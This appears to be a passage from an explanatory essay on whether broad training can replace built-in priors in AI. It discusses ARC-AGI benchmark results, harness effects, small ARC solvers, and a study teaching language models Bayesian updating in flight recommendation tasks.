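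This method makes it practical to search over texts, but its prior comes from whatever hypotheses the language model tends to generate. It samples from that prior without calculating the probability of any individual hypothesis, so it doesn't need to estimate P(z) for a long text. No person judges whether the hypotheses are plausible, so if the language model readily generated the snow rule, the prior would not penalise it.

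## How far broad training replaces a built-in prior

The prior in *Verbalized Particle Posterior* came from the language model's training text, not from a designer. Training may also be able to supply the prior in many other tasks. Few distributions will be new to a network that has trained on enough of them, and the network may learn a prior as useful as any that a designer could build in. In that case, researchers would gain more from widening a network's training than from giving it a human-like prior.

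Goddard and colleagues' experiments with linear rules lend this idea some support. The researchers knew which rules were new to their networks because they had generated all the training data. The companies that build the largest models rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders usually can't tell what is new to those models.

### Coverage and generalisation

A model can score higher because it generalises better or because fewer of the test questions are new to it. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of puzzles of the kinds it was trained on and 20 per cent of all others. If those kinds make up 70 per cent of a test, it scores 69 per cent. If the developer broadens the training to cover 95 per cent of the test, the score rises to 86.5 per cent, although the model is no better at unfamiliar puzzles.

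Keeping the test secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still broaden the model's training by generating thousands of similar puzzles for practice.

The direct solution is to score familiar and unfamiliar puzzles separately, but that requires a record of what the model was trained on. Without one, researchers can compare a model's gain on a well-known test with its gain on a little-known test of the same ability. Training aimed at the well-known test should raise that score more, while a general improvement should raise both. Researchers can also combine familiar rules in unusual ways and see whether accuracy falls.

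### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test how well people and machines learn new rules. The puzzles require only "core knowledge", or basic human expectations about things like objects, numbers and simple geometry. Each puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Examples of rules in Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) include moving objects as if gravity pulled them and removing everything except the largest structure.

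Two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an annual competition. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the organisers gave each puzzle to between 2 and 10 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. Every puzzle is therefore solvable by some people, but a typical person might not solve them all.

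Commercial language models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. At the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, with 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per puzzle. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, scored 90.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's own table lists GPT-6 Astra at 95.0 per cent in September 2026.

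These scores show that a learner can solve such puzzles without a hand-written prior about objects and shapes, but they don't show how the models learned to solve them. ARC's format and many of its puzzles are public, so developers could have generated similar puzzles for training. Training on puzzles that people designed around human expectations would also teach a human-like prior.

### Games without instructions

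ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. According to Chollet (2026), the games avoid language and, like the grids, rely only on core knowledge. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People with no instructions solved all 135 games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with a human baseline. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for each level was

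(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline scores only 1 per cent on a level, even if it finishes. The organisers also planned to stop a model at five times the human count, where finishing a level would still earn 4 per cent. Under that limit, an average below 1 per cent means that a model failed to finish most levels.

All the leading models scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark launched. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and an April revision of the benchmark's paper reported a best score of 0.50 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6.

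Expectations from training caused some of these failures. The foundation examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models repeatedly mistook new games for well-known ones such as Tetris and Pong. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and wasted its actions following the wrong rules. Broad training had given it a prior about games that put too much weight on a loose visual resemblance. The misleading pictures in Dubey and colleagues' game slowed people down for a similar reason.

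The models also had trouble combining what they had learned. By the sixth step of a painting game, Opus 4.7 had learned that one control rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never used the two together to reproduce the target picture.

Later models did far better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. ARC Prize reports Astra's score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It tested Astra with its Standard harness, software that connects a model to the game and works the same way for every company's models.

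The Standard harness carries over only a model's own notes from one move to the next. Astra used its notes to describe each game in a shorthand of its own that recorded the objects, the rules of their interaction and the order of the next moves. When the foundation let Astra run code, it wrote programs for individual games, including a maze solver and a model of moving patrols. Astra devised its descriptions as it played, whereas EMPA started with a language for describing games that its designers had supplied. A broadly trained network can therefore evidently form explicit, program-like hypotheses without being given a language for them.

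### The same weights with a better memory

Astra's score also depended heavily on how much information it could carry from one move to the next. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6 per cent with this harness and 62.7 per cent with the Standard one. Its best score was 99.9 per cent, at a lower reasoning setting.

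The model's weights, and any prior they contained, were the same in both tests, so the 36-point difference came from how well the model could accumulate evidence. A low score with a restrictive harness is therefore weak evidence that a model has poor expectations about new games.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 7.8 per cent in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and summaries. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold one, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

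With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, though the median player is an easier standard than the second-best of ten. The comparison counts only actions within the game, so it excludes both Astra's earlier practice and what people had learned from other games. It shows that Astra needed little new evidence, as a learner with a good prior would, but it doesn't show where the prior came from.

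ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Even a perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a system would do well in noisy settings or ones without a clear goal.

### A less familiar set of games

Claude Opus 5's results distinguish coverage from generalisation better, because the model also played a private collection of games. Anthropic developed it after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. ARC Prize attributes its high score to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may also have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof.

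The private collection is Witness, a benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, but it led on ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2 per cent, against around 20 per cent for models in Fable's class. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. The two benchmarks use different scales, so this comparison is rough.

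Results on individual games are more informative. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the same type, but Witness can't establish what Anthropic trained on. Two games are also too few to measure how much of the gain came from training coverage.

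Knowledge people supply by hand can be even narrower. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a harness people had built for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. A good score on the original task does not show how far the knowledge extends, whether designers wrote it down or a network learned it through practice.

### Small systems trained only on the puzzles

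Small systems avoid most of the uncertainty about training data, because their designers can say exactly what they used. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes the extreme case, CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights that trains from scratch on each puzzle alone, with the solution removed. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

CompressARC searches for a short description of the puzzle, much as a program learner searches for a short program. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) applies the same principle without CompressARC's network. It measures the length of a description as the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to describe the grids given that rule.

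*MADIL* (2025) uses log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to describe each grid cell without a model, because there are ten possible colours. If a puzzle has three examples on 10 × 10 grids, the three output grids take about 1,000 bits. If a 20-bit rule such as "reflect the grid" produces the outputs exactly, it replaces those 1,000 bits. If the rule gets five cells wrong, the description must also include corrections, at about 10 bits for the position and colour of each cell. The total is then 70 bits, so an exact rule that takes 40 bits would be better.

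CompressARC shows that a learner that prefers short descriptions can solve some new puzzles without training on any others, so training coverage cannot explain its success. But the network's design also affects which solutions have short descriptions, as the choice of primitives does for programs, so the preference for simplicity may not fully explain the result. CompressARC also leaves the other 80 per cent of the puzzles unsolved, and broader training or better priors could help with those.

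Training on other ARC puzzles raises the scores considerably. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the training puzzles and on the evaluation puzzles with their test answers hidden. The transformer solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that every concept needed in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. The network's task is therefore closer to compositional generalisation than to learning a new kind of rule.

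Cognizant, a technology company, reports that a transformer with 75 million weights scored about 76 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when allowed two answers per puzzle. The network trained from scratch on ARC data, including altered copies of the puzzles, in a little over four hours on one processor. Its designers also built in a small prior about space by making the network preserve the two-dimensional layout of the grids. The altered copies can teach it which changes leave a rule intact. The company doesn't separate the effects of these choices from the effect of the training data.

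On ARC-AGI-2, the same kind of network solved only about 17 per cent of tasks, and eight of them together solved about 22 per cent. Claude Opus 5 fell only from 97.5 per cent on the first set to 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. We would expect this smaller drop if broad training helped, but the networks also differ enormously in size and computation. ARC-AGI-2 is also harder, so unfamiliar rules do not fully explain the small network's drop.

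*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for programs that compress a puzzle, using hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge. AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with about 30 seconds of ordinary computing for each. This is nearly twice Vakde's score, and it came from an explicit human-like prior. However, the designers could see the public puzzles while building the system, so a hidden set would give a fairer estimate.

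Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, and scored 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard. ARC Prize lists NVARC's winning score as 24.0 per cent. The scores may come from different hidden sets, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the higher score suggests that the symbolic prior solves some puzzles NVARC misses.

The most broadly trained models currently score highest by a wide margin, but small systems with strong priors do much better than their size and data would suggest.

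### Teaching a language model to update

Broad training may give a language model useful expectations without teaching it to revise them well. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), using a simulated customer booking flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

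For each of four features, the customer has a strong or weak preference for high values, a strong or weak preference for low values, or no preference. These five options give 625 combinations across the four features. The study used 624 of them, presumably leaving out the customer with no preference on any feature.

The standard of comparison was an exact Bayesian model, which begins by treating all 624 customers as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every choice. If a customer picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the longest, the model raises the probability of customers who like low prices and of those who like long flights. If the customer later picks a cheap short flight over an expensive long one, a preference for long flights becomes much less likely. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the recommendations on 100 new sets of flights.

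The Bayesian model was right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google, stayed at 37 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. People improved from 39 to 47 per cent. The best of the eight language models, Llama 3 70B, went from 45 to 58 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step, presenting the flights as numbers, or extending the test to 30 rounds did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

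*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a later summary of the research, explains that language models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. That would be a reasonable starting point for real travellers, but it is a mistake to keep assuming it after a customer has repeatedly chosen expensive flights.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models further on ten conversations with each simulated customer. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the right flight. In the other, it gave the Bayesian model's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. Gemma reached 61 per cent after training on the correct answers and 76 per cent after training on the Bayesian model's recommendations.

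A network learns more from the Bayesian guesses than from correct answers, even though the guesses can be wrong. The correct answer in the first round depends on preferences that the customer has not yet revealed, so no method could reliably predict it from the conversation. The Bayesian guesses depend only on the available evidence, so they probably give the network a clearer signal of how recommendations should change as evidence accumulates when the number of conversations is limited. In theory, correct answers should also lead the network towards the Bayesian prediction if it sees enough of them. Qiu and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the advantage and rejected both.

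Changing the Bayesian model's prior made little difference to the training results. The prior also had no particularly human content, since it made a preference for expensive flights no less likely than one for cheap flights. The networks therefore seem to have learned mainly how to update their beliefs. After training, the recommendations of Gemma and the other two models matched the Bayesian model's about 80 per cent of the time.

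### How far the new skill carried

The researchers tested the trained models on other recommendation tasks without further training. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after the final round.

| Task | Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, as in training | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
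| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

The hotel task is close to the training task because the rule has the same form. Hotels also have four features, such as price and distance from the centre, and the model again infers how much the customer cares about each. Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of flight features from two to eight, adding ones such as the number of checked bags. This is a larger change because the number of possible customers grows exponentially with the number of features. The trained models kept most of their accuracy relative to the Bayesian model, and training on the Bayesian model's guesses remained the better method.

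Web shopping is less like the training task. The products are real items with long descriptions, and customers' possible preferences, such as a machine-washable shirt in a certain size, are too numerous and varied for the researchers to write an exact Bayesian model. Bayesian teaching still improved all three language models, though its advantage over training on correct answers shrank to 3 points for Qwen. Training directly on shopping conversations worked better than either.

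Even the shopping task has the same basic form as the flight task, because a customer with fixed preferences chooses from a short list and corrects the assistant after each round. The tests therefore support transfer between kinds of recommendation, but they do not show that the models would update well when diagnosing a fault or weighing evidence in a scientific dispute. The transfer also relied on broad training, because a network trained only on flight tables could not have read the product descriptions.

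These models are now old, and their low scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the same teaching would help larger models or models trained to reason in words.

In the last test, 500 real people stated their preferences and then chose flights. The untrained language models did well from the start, apparently because most people's preferences are predictable, but they did not improve over the rounds. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did improve. They also outperformed the exact Bayesian model, which assumed that every combination of preferences was equally common and that people always chose in line with their stated preferences, though they often did not.
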